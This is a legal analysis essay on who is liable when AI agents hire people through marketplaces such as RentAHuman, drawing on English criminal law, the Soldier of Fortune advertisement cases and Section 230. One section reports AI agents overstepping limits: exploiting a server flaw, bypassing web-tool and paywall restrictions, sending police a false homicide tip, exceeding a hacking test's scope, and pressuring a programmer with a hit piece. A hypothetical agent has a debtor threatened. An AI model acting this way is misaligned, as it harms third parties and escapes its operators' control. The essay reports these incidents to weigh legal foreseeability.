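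Oddly, a merely reckless operator may be at greater risk of liability when the worker is innocent than when the worker knows that the job is a crime. English courts generally treat an informed adult's free choice as breaking the chain of causation, so the operator normally has not legally caused a crime that the worker knowingly commits. The operator can then only be an accessory, which requires intent. Krook is too severe on this point because he relies on Chan Wing-siu, a 1985 decision that made it enough to foresee an accomplice's further crime as a possibility. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in Jogee in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intent.

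Krook also underrates negligence, which he argues is hard to apply to operators because they cannot always foresee an agent's decisions. But courts usually require only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Ordinary negligence is seldom a crime, but victims can get compensation for it, which an analysis of criminal liability alone leaves out.

The operator may also be a company. Krook explains that English law has traditionally treated a company as having a guilty mind only if its most senior people had one, and they will rarely read an agent's listings. He prefers an Australian approach that infers a company's state of mind from the systems it runs, and suggests applying it to developers. It would suit operators equally well, such as a debt-collection firm that sets its agent a recovery target and never checks how the agent meets it.

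Britain also has offences of failing to prevent certain crimes, which Krook mentions only in a passage on jurisdiction. Since September 2025, a large organisation without reasonable procedures to prevent fraud can be guilty if an employee, or somebody else providing services on its behalf, commits fraud to benefit it. A worker hired by software might count as somebody providing such services, though the software itself does not.

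Krook's reforms would make operators and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for products that endanger society at large. He compares an operator to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who can be liable in England without being at fault. Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards would be an offence. Workers would also have to look into suspicious jobs, although someone paid $10 for one errand can't investigate much.

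He proposes no duty for the platform. He comes closest when discussing how to punish agents, where he raises the idea that an agent should have to identify itself and its owner before entering a platform. The omission is strange in a paper about hiring through online marketplaces, since the platform can refuse a listing before any worker sees it.

### Evidence that agents exceed their instructions

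How much an operator should foresee depends partly on how agents have behaved so far. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident involving the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

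According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send a local police department a tip about a homicide. The tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and the agent left the name and contact fields blank. Of the reported incidents, this is the most like a bad listing, because the agent sent false text that people might have acted on.

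A more serious case occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the model had a hacking task and internet access, and was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

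Writing in September 2026 about earlier security incidents, Anthropic stressed that its models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Anthropic offered this as a sign that the misbehaviour was narrow, but it is not very reassuring for an operator, because an agent that has someone threaten a debtor is also still trying to collect the invoice. Krook gives the example of an agent that put pressure on a programmer after he rejected its code, publishing what the programmer called "a personalized hit piece" about him.

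None of these agents hired anyone, so the evidence that agents would overreach on a marketplace is indirect. It does show that agents sometimes choose harmful methods nobody requested. As such reports accumulate, operators will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the risk.

### The operator and the worker in the three test examples

The worker in the account-farming example knows what the job is, but perhaps not what it is for. Burning down a warehouse, as the Leyton arsonists did, is a crime whatever the reason, but opening 100 email accounts may only break the provider's terms. Krook cites Johnson v Youden (1950) for the rule that a helper must know the essential facts of the offence. So the worker becomes an accessory to a later fraud if they know that fraud is the aim or are wilfully blind to it. A stranger's request for 100 accounts with the same password is a good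 reason to suspect fraud. An operator who ordered the accounts for fraud is liable as a principal once the fraud takes place, and may be liable earlier for preparing it.

JURIST gives the example of surveillance split among several workers, where an operator tells the agent to "find out everything you can about this person's daily routine". If the aim is stalking, the operator is the wrongdoer and the workers are innocent agents. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 fits this division well, because it covers people who know that their conduct amounts to harassment and those who ought to know because a reasonable person with the same information would realise it. A worker who knows about only one errand is less likely to meet either test than the operator, who has all the information.

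The Leyton investigation uncovered a real job of this kind. Somebody carefully filmed the layout and surroundings of two Mayfair businesses for Earl, who was planning to attack them. Cheema-Grubb did not name the person who did the filming, but she counted the reconnaissance against Earl when she sentenced him for preparing the attacks. The police could connect the filming to Earl because they had his phone. They would find it much harder to connect three separate errands to an operator who works through an agent under several identities.

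In agent overreach, the worker is normally the guilty party. Someone paid to frighten a debtor knows what they are doing, and taking the order from software is no defence. The operator is probably not criminally liable, because they did not intend the threat and the worker's free choice breaks the chain of causation. That could change if the operator reads the worker's report and lets the agent use the same method on the next debtor. The first debtor could still sue the operator for negligence.

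The agent might also disguise the job, for instance by paying a large man to deliver an envelope and then wait silently at the debtor's door. The man might reasonably think he is waiting for a reply. If the operator never considered the risk either, nobody has committed a crime, even if the debtor is frightened, so the platform cannot be an accessory. The debtor would have to show that the operator was careless in letting the agent hire people, or that the platform was careless in publishing the listing.

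## Soldier of Fortune: a magazine sued over advertisements for hired killers

American courts have considered whether a publisher can be negligent for running an advertisement that leads to violence. In the 1980s, several people found contract killers through the classified pages of *Soldier of Fortune*, a monthly magazine about mercenaries and military affairs, and victims and their families sued the magazine for negligence. Two of the cases reached federal appeals courts, where the magazine won the first and lost the second.

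### Two advertisements, two murders

| | Eimann | Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | John Wayne Hearn, with a partner who soon quit | Richard Savage |
| Issues | September to November 1984 | June 1985 to March 1986 |
| Crime | Hearn shot Sandra Black in Texas in February 1985 | Savage's associate shot Richard Braun near Atlanta in August 1985 and wounded his son Michael, 16 |
| Who paid | Her husband, who offered $10,000 | His business partner |
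| Jury's award | $9.4 million, including $7.5 million to punish the magazine | $12.375 million, including $10 million to punish the magazine |
| After the appeal | Nothing | $4.375 million, because the trial judge had cut the punitive part to $2 million |

Hearn's advertisement offered former Marines for "high risk assignments, U.S. or overseas" and listed skills such as jungle warfare. In *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc*, Judge Davis (1989) records that Hearn testified he wanted bodyguard work, and he placed seven men with an oil company in Lebanon. But about 90% of his callers wanted something illegal, such as a beating, a bombing or a murder. Robert Black had already asked at least four friends or colleagues to help kill his wife when he first called Hearn, but that call was about bodyguard work.

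Savage's advertisement was headed "GUN FOR HIRE". It described a "professional mercenary" who was "very private", and ended: "Body guard, courier, and other special skills. All jobs considered." Savage testified that he had wanted only lawful work. He got 30 to 40 calls a week, most of them proposing crimes, according to Judge Anderson (1992) in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc*.

The magazine had helped write the advertisement. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc*, the trial judge, Hobbs (1991), found that its advertising manager had changed "any and all jobs considered" to "all jobs considered" because she thought the original was too vague. She testified that she took "gun for hire" to mean a bodyguard.

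The evidence of earlier misuse was much the same in both cases. Seven to nine of the roughly 2,000 classified advertisements the magazine had printed since 1975 were linked to crimes or criminal plots, and police had contacted the staff during two investigations. One investigation led to the trial of a Houston man who had advertised for a poisons expert to kill his wife. The publisher, Robert K. Brown, denied knowing of any link. The magazine subscribed to a service that clipped every article mentioning it from hundreds of publications, yet the magazine's collection of clippings contained none of the reports about these crimes, not even those in national magazines. If an employee had thrown them away, that employee would have had actual knowledge, but the Brauns needed to prove only constructive knowledge.

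Braun's sons settled their judgment against the magazine for $200,000, about 5% of the award, according to The Fine Print's *She Soldiers On*. In his column in the May 1993 issue of *Soldier of Fortune*, Brown gloated that the plaintiffs had found only second-hand furniture and obsolete computers to seize. A start-up with three employees might have little more. The Los Angeles Times' *Soldier of Fortune Found Liable in ‘Gun for Hire’ Ad* notes that the magazine had stopped running such advertisements in 1986. This was four years before the Braun verdict, so bad publicity or the threat of lawsuits probably had more effect than the judgment.

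### The negligence test, with numbers

Both appeals courts used a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in United States v. Carroll Towing in 1947. A defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the gravity of that harm. Neither court put figures into the formula, but the evidence in Eimann includes some.

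If nine advertisements in 2,000 led to crime, P is 0.45%. We can use $1.9 million for L, the sum the jury awarded to compensate for Sandra Black's death. This is probably too high as an average, because the other crimes included extortion and jailbreaks. P × L is 0.0045 × $1,900,000, or $8,550 per advertisement. A precaution that prevents only some of the crimes avoids only part of that harm, so its burden has to be smaller. The costs and success rates in the table below are assumed.

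| Precaution | Burden per advertisement | Crimes prevented, of nine | Harm avoided per advertisement | Does the magazine owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text and refuse blatant offers of crime | $5 | 1 | $950 | Yes |
| Investigate every advertiser | $500 | 0 | $0 | No |
| Refuse every advertisement for personal services | The value of the average advertisement | 9 | $8,550 | Yes, unless that value is above $8,550 |

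The zero in the second row is based on Hearn's case. He had no criminal record and gave the magazine his real name, address and telephone number, so an investigation would have found nothing suspicious. Zero is a pessimistic assumption for advertisers in general. If investigating caught even one of the nine, it would prevent $950 of harm at a cost of $500, and the magazine would have a duty to do it.

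The last row is what the Black family's lawyer asked for, and its result counts against the magazine, because few classified advertisements can have been worth $8,550 to the magazine, the advertiser and the readers combined. If the average harm were a tenth of the assumed figure, the threshold would still be $855. P may also be too low, because Davis describes the 2,000 advertisements as all the classifieds in one passage and as only those for personal services in another. If there were fewer than 2,000 advertisements for personal services, the risk from each was greater.

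Davis nevertheless decided that the burden outweighed the risk. He counted the value of advertising to society, and compared its dangers to those of fast roads and handgun sales, which Americans accept. He also worried about the effect on publishers of having to reject every ambiguous advertisement. But a court could use the formula to hold this magazine liable and still excuse most publishers, since most have no such record of crimes. Park Dietz, the family's expert psychiatrist, suggested that an advertisement like Hearn's would not have the same connotations in Vanity Fair. A better argument for the result is that refusing an advertisement doesn't always prevent the crime. Black had been looking for a killer since 1982 and might have found one elsewhere.

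### Liability for what the text shows

The two juries had answered different questions. In Eimann, jurors could hold the magazine liable if a reasonable publisher would have concluded that the advertisement "could reasonably be interpreted" as an offer to commit crimes. They could consider the advertisement's context, including the magazine's articles, readers and other advertisements. Davis rejected this standard because almost any suspicious phrase would satisfy it.

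Hobbs gave the Braun jury a narrower test. The magazine had no duty to investigate every advertisement, and it was liable only if the text on its face presented a "clearly identifiable unreasonable risk" that the advertiser was offering to commit serious violent crime. Anderson approved this test and agreed with the jury's verdict. He relied on the combination of phrases, especially the two lawful jobs for a man with a gun followed by "other special skills" and "all jobs". "Gun for hire" alone would not always be enough, since somebody might use it as a joke or a metaphor. One of the three appeal judges accepted the test but dissented because he found the advertisement ambiguous.

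Under these rulings, a publisher need not investigate its advertisers, but must refuse an advertisement if its text alone would show a reasonable publisher a clearly identifiable unreasonable risk. This is not a national rule, because the appeals courts were applying the negligence law of Texas and Georgia. The Supreme Court declined to review Braun in January 1993, as the American Journalism Review reported, but its refusal created no precedent.

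Publishers don't have to investigate beyond an advertisement's text because such a duty would threaten free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects advertisements, though not those for illegal activity. Anderson reasoned that an advertiser has a strong interest in getting its message out, but a publisher gains little from any single advertisement and will drop it if it might bring a lawsuit. A duty to investigate would therefore keep out honest advertisers too, and cost publishers revenue that pays for their journalism.

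In a third case, Norman Norwood said that men hired through Savage's advertisement and a similar one had repeatedly tried to kill him. Judge Waters (1987), in *Norwood v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc*, rejected the magazine's claim to an absolute privilege and left the question of negligence to a jury. A Los Angeles Times editorial about Braun, *A Hit Job on Publications?*, protested that publishers cannot "divine the intent of advertisers", but the rule doesn't require them to. Savage said he had no criminal intent when he placed the advertisement, and the magazine was still liable because the risk lay in how readers would understand it.

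A more serious objection is that the rule rewards ambiguous wording, but ambiguity does not protect a publisher if the criminal meaning is still reasonably plain. At an earlier stage of *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine*, Hobbs (1990) refused to accept that only wording like "assassin available for hire" would be clear enough.

That deals with euphemisms, but not with bland advertisements. One that had been tied to a kidnapping and extortion plot offered only "Recovery and collection" by agents who would "guarantee results". Dietz had tried to use code words to tell criminal advertisements from lawful ones, but he gave up and testified that "the code system doesn't work."

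Both advertisements attracted mostly criminal callers, although the courts considered one innocuous and the other sinister, which is also a problem for the rule. Anderson treated Savage's calls as evidence that the danger was obvious from his text, but by that reasoning Hearn's text was dangerous too. Even an innocent question could mislead readers. In about 1980 Susan Katz Keating, a student journalist who wanted to write about mercenaries, placed an advertisement asking "Are you a mercenary?" She told The Fine Print that she got a huge response by post, as well as visits from "some federal types". Readers were probably reacting to the magazine as much as to the words, and a rule confined to the text doesn't account for that.

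### The rule applied to an agent marketplace

A US statute now bars many such claims against online platforms, but the Braun rule is still a useful measure of what a careful platform should notice. The killers in the magazine advertised their skills, whereas hirers on RentAHuman describe the task, so the text usually reveals more about what will happen. Under that rule, a platform could not excuse itself by showing that no employee had read a listing, because the test is what the words would have conveyed to a reasonable publisher.

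The account-farming listing is the most blatant of the three examples but may still fall outside the rule. The Braun jury had to find a risk of serious violent crime, and Hobbs said that publishers had no duty to investigate where the harm was "far less dangerous than murder". Anderson wrote more broadly of "substantial danger of harm to the public", which might include large-scale fraud. But American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence.

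Surveillance split across several listings fails for the opposite reason. Stalking can end in violence, but no single listing shows the risk. The family in Eimann also relied on context, and Davis objected that nothing connected the earlier crimes to Hearn. Three listings from one account, all for following the same person, would be much better evidence than those crimes, but a court would have to go beyond Braun to use it.

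In agent overreach, the platform's liability depends on how the agent words the task. A listing that offers money for frightening a debtor into paying is more explicit than Savage's advertisement, and the platform would probably be liable if the worker hurt the debtor, even if the operator never wanted a threat. The worker's own decision to commit a crime might protect the operator under English criminal law, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the platform in Georgia, where a foreseeable crime does not break the chain of causation. If the agent disguises the job as a delivery, the listing is as bland as "Recovery and collection" and the debtor would probably lose a suit against the platform.

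### Whether automated screening changes the sum

The part of B that worried Davis in Eimann was the lawful business publishers would lose if they had to refuse everything ambiguous. Reading the advertisements was not the main burden, since the magazine's staff already handled them. Software can read a listing for a fraction of a cent, but it reduces that loss of business only if it makes few mistakes.

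Suppose that one listing in 10,000 would cause $100,000 of harm and that a filter would stop it. The filter then avoids an average of $10 of harm per listing. Running it costs one cent per listing, and each lawful listing it wrongly refuses costs the people involved $50. If it wrongly refuses 5% of listings, the burden is $2.51 per listing and the platform should use it. If it wrongly refuses 30%, the burden is $15.01 and the platform need not. The break-even rate is just under 20%, and it would be exactly 20% if running the filter were free.

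YeckehZaare's results on RentAHuman suggest that keyword filters have the same weakness Dietz found in his code words. An AI model that reads the whole listing should do better, but neither a person nor a model could have detected a murder plan in Hearn's advertisement, because he had not yet agreed to kill anyone.

A platform could also hold a doubtful listing and ask what the worker is supposed to do, an option neither appeals court weighed. An agent can answer within seconds. If each question costs $1, again an assumed figure, and the filter queries 30% of lawful listings instead of refusing them, the burden is only 31 cents per listing. Some posters will lie, so asking would prevent less harm than refusing, but it would be worthwhile even if it stopped only one in 20 harmful listings.

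On cost alone, a platform probably owes more care over ambiguous listings than a magazine did in 1989, but the constitutional limit is harder to overcome. Automatically screening a listing's words is consistent with Braun, because the platform is still judging the text on its face. Questioning the poster, or comparing a listing with others from the same account, is closer to the investigation that Anderson said publishers did not owe. He reasoned that such a duty would drive out lawful advertisements, so a victim would need evidence that the platform could make these checks without turning away many honest hirers.

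## eBay and the American immunity for online platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, bars most civil claims that would hold an online business liable for what its users post. If Richard Savage had placed his "gun for hire" advertisement on a website twenty years later, the Braun family would probably have lost before trial. The statute covers marketplaces as well as social networks, so RentAHuman would almost certainly rely on it if a victim sued in the United States.

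### Why Congress passed Section 230

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its financial bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The brokerage sued Prodigy for libel. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it enforced content rules with moderators and screening software. This made it as responsible for each post as a newspaper is for its letters page. In 1991 a federal court had cleared a rival, CompuServe, which didn't review what appeared on the forum at issue. A service that tried to remove harmful posts therefore faced a greater risk of liability than one that ignored them.

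EPIC's *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation*, a privacy group's summary of a pending appeal, describes a "moderator's dilemma" in which a company has to remove everything harmful, remove nothing, or stop hosting other people's content. Congress responded with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider".

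In 1997 a federal appeals court held in Zeran v. America Online that a service keeps this immunity even after a victim has complained. So how much the service knew, which matters a lot in negligence and criminal law, makes little difference here. The court thought it impossible for services to screen "each of their millions of postings". That reasoning hardly applies to a site with a few hundred listings, such as RentAHuman, but Section 230 has no exception for platforms small enough to read every listing.

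The defence has three elements. The defendant must provide an "interactive computer service", the claim must rest on information that somebody else provided, and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information. Any marketplace website is such a service, so the disputes are about who provided the information and whether the claim is really about publishing.

Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal cases, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Preempts Clean Air Act Lawsuit Over “Defeat Device” Apps* (2024). State criminal cases have no such exception, because the section overrides state laws that conflict with it. A 2018 amendment, FOSTA, adds an exception for sex trafficking and prostitution.

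Section 230 also does not affect intellectual property law, so the owner of a trademark or copyright can sue a platform over its users' infringements, though such suits can fail. The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeits and largely lost in 2010, because the vendors had sold the goods and eBay knew of the problem only in general terms. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that lower courts had held liable for its customers' file sharing. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) welcomed the ruling.

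### The environmental case against eBay

In September 2023 the federal government sued eBay on behalf of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It counted at least 343,011 defeat devices, which disable a vehicle's emission controls, for sale on the site. It also counted at least 23,000 illegal pesticides and 5,614 paint removers containing methylene chloride, a solvent that the EPA restricts. In *United States v. eBay Inc* (Eastern District of New York, 2024), Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed the whole case.

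Most of the case failed for reasons unrelated to Section 230. The statutes on defeat devices and pesticides prohibit selling the products or offering them for sale. Merchant held that a seller must own or possess the goods, and eBay never does. She also held that eBay had not caused the sales. Its help with drafting listings, its advertisements and its coupons gave people reasons to sell on eBay, but no reason to sell defeat devices. She took this distinction from a 2008 case about discriminatory housing advertisements on Craigslist, where the court noted that the site did not offer a lower price to people who posted discriminatory ads.

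The paint removers were different because the law governing them also covers anyone who introduces the product into commerce. Merchant accepted that the government had a valid claim here, and only Section 230 defeated it. The immunity decided the outcome for only about 1.5% of the products, although the ruling is well known as a victory for it.

On that claim, the government argued that it was suing over eBay's own conduct. eBay helps write listings, promotes them, restricts direct contact between buyer and seller, takes the payment, keeps a fee, handles disputes and guarantees delivery. RentAHuman does several of these things too. Merchant replied that automatic prompts and payment software are neutral and do not contribute to what makes a product illegal. That is a good answer to the suggestion that eBay helped create the unlawful listings, but it doesn't explain why taking money and guaranteeing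 delivery should count as publishing, which Merchant addressed in only one sentence.

eBay could hardly plead ignorance. In June 2020 the EPA had ordered it to stop selling particular pesticides, and 20 of those products were still available when the EPA extended the order in July 2021. Merchant dismissed this claim as well, because a company that had not sold or distributed the pesticides could not have disobeyed an order to stop.

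The government appealed in November 2024, according to *EPA Appeals Dismissal of Suit Against eBay* by the law firm Sidley. The firm's later note, *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay*, reports that the new administration asked for more time, described the issues as "potentially far-reaching", and dropped the appeal on 24 April 2025. The dismissal therefore stands, but other judges do not have to follow it.

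Four months later, the appeals court that would have heard an appeal in the eBay case let a suit against another company go ahead. EZ Lynk sells a device and an app through which drivers install "delete tunes", software written by outsiders that switches off emission controls. In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (Second Circuit, 2025), the judges applied the material contribution test, under which a platform loses its immunity if it directly and materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. According to the complaint, EZ Lynk had worked with makers of delete tunes before its launch, and one of them helped to run its customer forum. The judges inferred that EZ Lynk might have deliberately courted these makers. Under this test, a marketplace that merely tolerates account farmers would probably keep its immunity, as eBay did, but it could lose that immunity if its staff recruit them.

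### The pill presses

eBay had already paid to end another dispute with the government, eight months before Merchant's ruling. It concerned pill presses, which criminals use to turn fentanyl into convincing copies of prescription tablets. According to the DEA's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations* (2024), hundreds of people who bought a press on eBay also bought counterfeit moulds there, and prosecutors have since convicted many of eBay's pill press buyers of trafficking.

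Selling a pill press is legal, but *Stop the Presses! DEA and DOJ Fine eBay for not Reporting Sales* (Gilbert, 2024) explains that the Controlled Substances Act requires sellers to identify each buyer and record the details of the sale. They must also report the order orally when the buyer places it and file a form within 15 days of shipping. The government alleged that eBay had done none of this since October 2015. A company can meet these requirements without changing any listings, so eBay would have found it harder to argue that this claim targeted its publishing.

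The settlement is weak evidence of what the law requires, though. eBay denied that the Act applied to it, as Seal (2024) reported in *EBay to Settle DOJ's Pill Press Probe for $59 Million*, and admitted nothing. If eBay doesn't sell the defeat devices on its site, it arguably doesn't sell the pill presses either. It could also have argued that it would have to monitor listings to find out which sales the Act covered. No court ruled on either argument. In the settlement, eBay accepted some duty to monitor. It promised to keep its ban on pill presses and to send quarterly reports of listings that had broken its rules and led to sales.

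The Act doesn't cover errands, so Congress or a regulator would have to write a similar rule for platforms where agents hire people.

### Where the immunity stops

Roommates.com matched people who had a room with people who needed one. It required users to select their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children from menus, and then filtered the results by these answers. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company was itself a provider of this information, because it had required the answers that were allegedly illegal. The company kept its immunity for an open box in which users could write whatever they liked. Losing the immunity only means that a court has to consider the claim, so the company could still win the case. It did so in 2012, when the same court decided that the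 housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate.

Daniel v. Armslist shows how much a platform can do before it contributes materially. In 2012 a court order barred Radcliffe Haughton from having a gun. He used a search filter on Armslist, a site for firearms advertisements, to find private sellers, who did not have to check his background. He bought a pistol from one of them in a car park and killed his wife and two other women the next day. His stepdaughter argued that Armslist had designed its site to help people like him avoid background checks. In 2019 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that Section 230 barred her claim because lawful buyers could use the same filter. It also held that it didn't matter whether Armslist had intended the misuse. One judge dissented, arguing that the claim was about Armslist's own design choices.

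HomeAway and Airbnb lost a case in the same year because their duty arose later, when a user tried to book. Santa Monica, in California, allowed short-term rentals only in homes on a city register, and prohibited the two companies from completing bookings for any others. The companies argued that the ordinance would in practice force them to take down unlawful listings. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because they could leave every listing up and had only to check each booking request against the register before taking payment. The court did not consider this check to be monitoring of what users had written.

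Lemmon v. Snap concerned a feature the company had built itself, a Snapchat filter that printed a user's speed on a photograph. Many young people believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents sued for negligent design. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because Snap could have made the product safer without removing or altering anything a user had posted.

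The Armslist and Lemmon rulings are hard to reconcile if design is the only question. Armslist's filter did harm only by leading a buyer to another user's advertisement, whereas the danger in Lemmon existed even if nobody ever saw the photograph. The Ninth Circuit made the same distinction in 2025, when it rejected a product claim against the dating app Grindr because the design at issue was how the app connected users.

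### Rulings and bills in 2025 and 2026

In California v. Meta, decided on 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge refuses it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that platforms will now have to fight long and expensive cases that they should have won at the start. Mike Masnick makes the same complaint on Techdirt's *section 230* page, arguing that early dismissal was the statute's main value. The objection has merit for small companies such as RentAHuman, which is based within the Ninth Circuit and might settle a weak claim because it couldn't afford to fight it.

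Lawyers have also built on Lemmon. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state pursue a case over young people's heavy use of Instagram, according to WLF's *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026). MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported that Meta asked the US Supreme Court in August to review the decision. The Court has tended to avoid the subject. In May it declined to hear a case in which the Ninth Circuit had given X immunity from some claims over child abuse images, according to Mealey's *High Court Won’t Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026).

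States that try to make platforms screen content have had less success. *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas* (Calvert, 2026) describes a July ruling that blocked a Texas law requiring platforms to monitor and filter content, over a dissent that would have narrowed Section 230. A state that required marketplaces to filter listings from AI agents could expect a similar challenge.

Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in December 2025 to repeal Section 230 after two years. Section 230 is still in force. By November 2026, senators were hoping to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

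### When software writes the listing

Section 230 protects a platform only against claims about information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as any "person or entity" responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. This protection probably covers an AI agent's listing, even though the agent is not a person and a victim could argue that the listing has no provider other than the platform that displays it. Whoever set the agent up, gave it a goal and let it post is at least partly responsible for the listing, and the company that built the model may be too. The platform needs to show only that the information came from someone else, not that either of them foresaw the text.

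The platform has to prove its defence, which could be difficult when an agent has registered with only a name and an email address. But it shouldn't have to name the agent's operator. America Online won Zeran without ever identifying the person who had posted the messages.

The answer changes if the platform's own model writes the listing. At oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside Section 230. He was thinking aloud and the Court didn't decide the point, but his reading fits the words of the statute, because a company that runs a text generator is responsible at least in part for what it produces. Under the material contribution test, a court would then decide whether the platform's part is what made the listing unlawful. The table applies the test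 to four jobs a marketplace might give its model.

| The model's job | Immunity probably survives | Immunity probably fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the listing | It corrects the operator's spelling | It adds the unlawful part, such as the shared password |
| Splitting the task | It posts a list of errands separately, in the operator's words | It turns a request to follow somebody into errands that hide the purpose |
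| Setting the price | It applies one formula to all tasks | It recommends a higher price because the task is illegal |
| Matching workers | It ranks them by distance, skill and price | It picks workers who have accepted illegal tasks before |

Courts disagree most about matching. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit protected a social network that had recommended groups and sent alerts through which a man found a heroin dealer. In 2024 the Third Circuit ruled that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her a video of a choking challenge. Under that reasoning, a platform might not be immune for selecting a worker for an unlawful task, even if its model treats all tasks alike.

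A platform can safely use a model to refuse listings, since Congress wanted to encourage this kind of moderation after Stratton Oakmont. The platform runs a greater risk if it also uses the model to tell posters how to fix a refused listing. If an agent learns this way to leave out the words "shared password" and tries again, the platform has helped it disguise the job.

### Whether escrow and hiring count as publishing

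The Ninth Circuit is considering a closely related question in the appeal that EPIC summarises. Players have sued Apple, Google and Meta under gambling and racketeering laws over casino games that sell virtual chips players can never cash out. The companies require the games to use their payment systems and keep 30% of each purchase. In *In Re: Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Edward Davila refused to use Section 230 to dismiss the claims about payment, although he had earlier held that it protected the companies' promotion of the games.

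Davila asked two questions the Ninth Circuit had set out in 2024: where the duty comes from, and what it would require the platform to do. As he read the cases, Section 230 bars the claim if the duty arises from publishing or if it would force the platform to monitor what users post. EPIC, which supports the players, argues that Section 230 bars the claim only if both conditions are met.

In its opening brief on appeal, Meta (2026) argues that charging for content is still publishing, as when Audible sells an audiobook or Substack a newsletter. It adds that it would have to examine every game to find the ones that count as gambling in each state. By Meta's account, Davila answered that the company could avoid this by not processing payments for anyone's content. Meta replies that any website can avoid monitoring by closing down. That objection is fair, and it would be even stronger for a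 marketplace, which would have little business left without payments. The players had filed their response in the Ninth Circuit by July 2026, but the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Meta's comparison with Audible doesn't help a hiring platform much. Audible's customer pays to receive content, but an operator on RentAHuman pays for a person to go somewhere and do something long after the platform has published the listing, which is closer to booking a holiday home. Merchant treated payment processing as neutral in the eBay case, but mainly when deciding whether eBay had helped to make the products illegal.

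Meta's point about monitoring is better. To withhold money from unlawful tasks, a platform must read the tasks, and under Davila's interpretation of the cases, Section 230 would bar a duty to do so. A platform could meet a duty to identify whoever pays for each task, or to check the payer against an official list, without reading the tasks. HomeAway supports duties like these, and they are probably the most that American law could impose on a hiring platform without a change to Section 230.

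The Northern District of California notes that Section 230 does not bar claims for breaking a promise or making a false statement, even when the promise was about moderation. RentAHuman's "certified" badge might be such a statement. If the platform told workers that the badge meant it had checked the hirer, a worker who relied on that and was harmed could sue over the badge.

### The three test examples

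**Account farming.** An email provider that sued RentAHuman over the listing for 100 accounts would probably lose. Its best precedent is a 2009 ruling against Accusearch, a company that sold confidential phone records it had paid researchers to obtain. The Second Circuit cites that case as an example of material contribution, because Accusearch had asked for the unlawful material and paid for it. The provider could argue that RentAHuman pays for the accounts when it releases the escrow, but both the money and the idea for the listing came from the operator. RentAHuman's invitation to "post anything" resembles the open comment box for which Roommates.com kept its immunity. Complaints about the listing would not change the result, though they could matter a great deal to a federal prosecutor. RentAHuman would probably lose its immunity if it offered a template for ordering accounts in bulk.

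**Split surveillance.** If an outside agent writes the three errands, a claim that the platform should have connected them is a claim that it should have monitored its users, which Section 230 bars. The victim would do better to rely on Lemmon and attack the design of the registration system, which lets one operator hire under several identities. The platform could fix that without reading the errands. This argument is reasonable, but the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar one in 2024 in a case about Yolo, an anonymous messaging app whose users had bullied teenagers, so the platform would probably win. It would probably lose if the operator had typed in the whole request and the platform's own model had divided it up, because the platform would then have written the errands and concealed their purpose. The platform could reply that its model is a neutral tool that divides up weddings and house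 moves in the same way, but the neutral tools in the eBay and Armslist cases did not write the harmful text.

**Agent overreach.** The debtor's argument that nobody other than the platform provided the listing is strongest here, because the software generated the threat without the operator asking for it. But accepting that argument would leave the platform as the only possible provider, though it had contributed nothing, so a court would more likely hold the operator responsible for what the agent posted. Section 230 would then protect the platform from a claim that a magazine might well have lost under Braun for printing the same words. If the agent had asked for "firm collection" and the platform's drafting model had changed this to a visit that would scare the debtor into paying, the platform would have supplied the threat itself. Section 230 would then probably not block the claim, though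 the debtor would still have to prove negligence.

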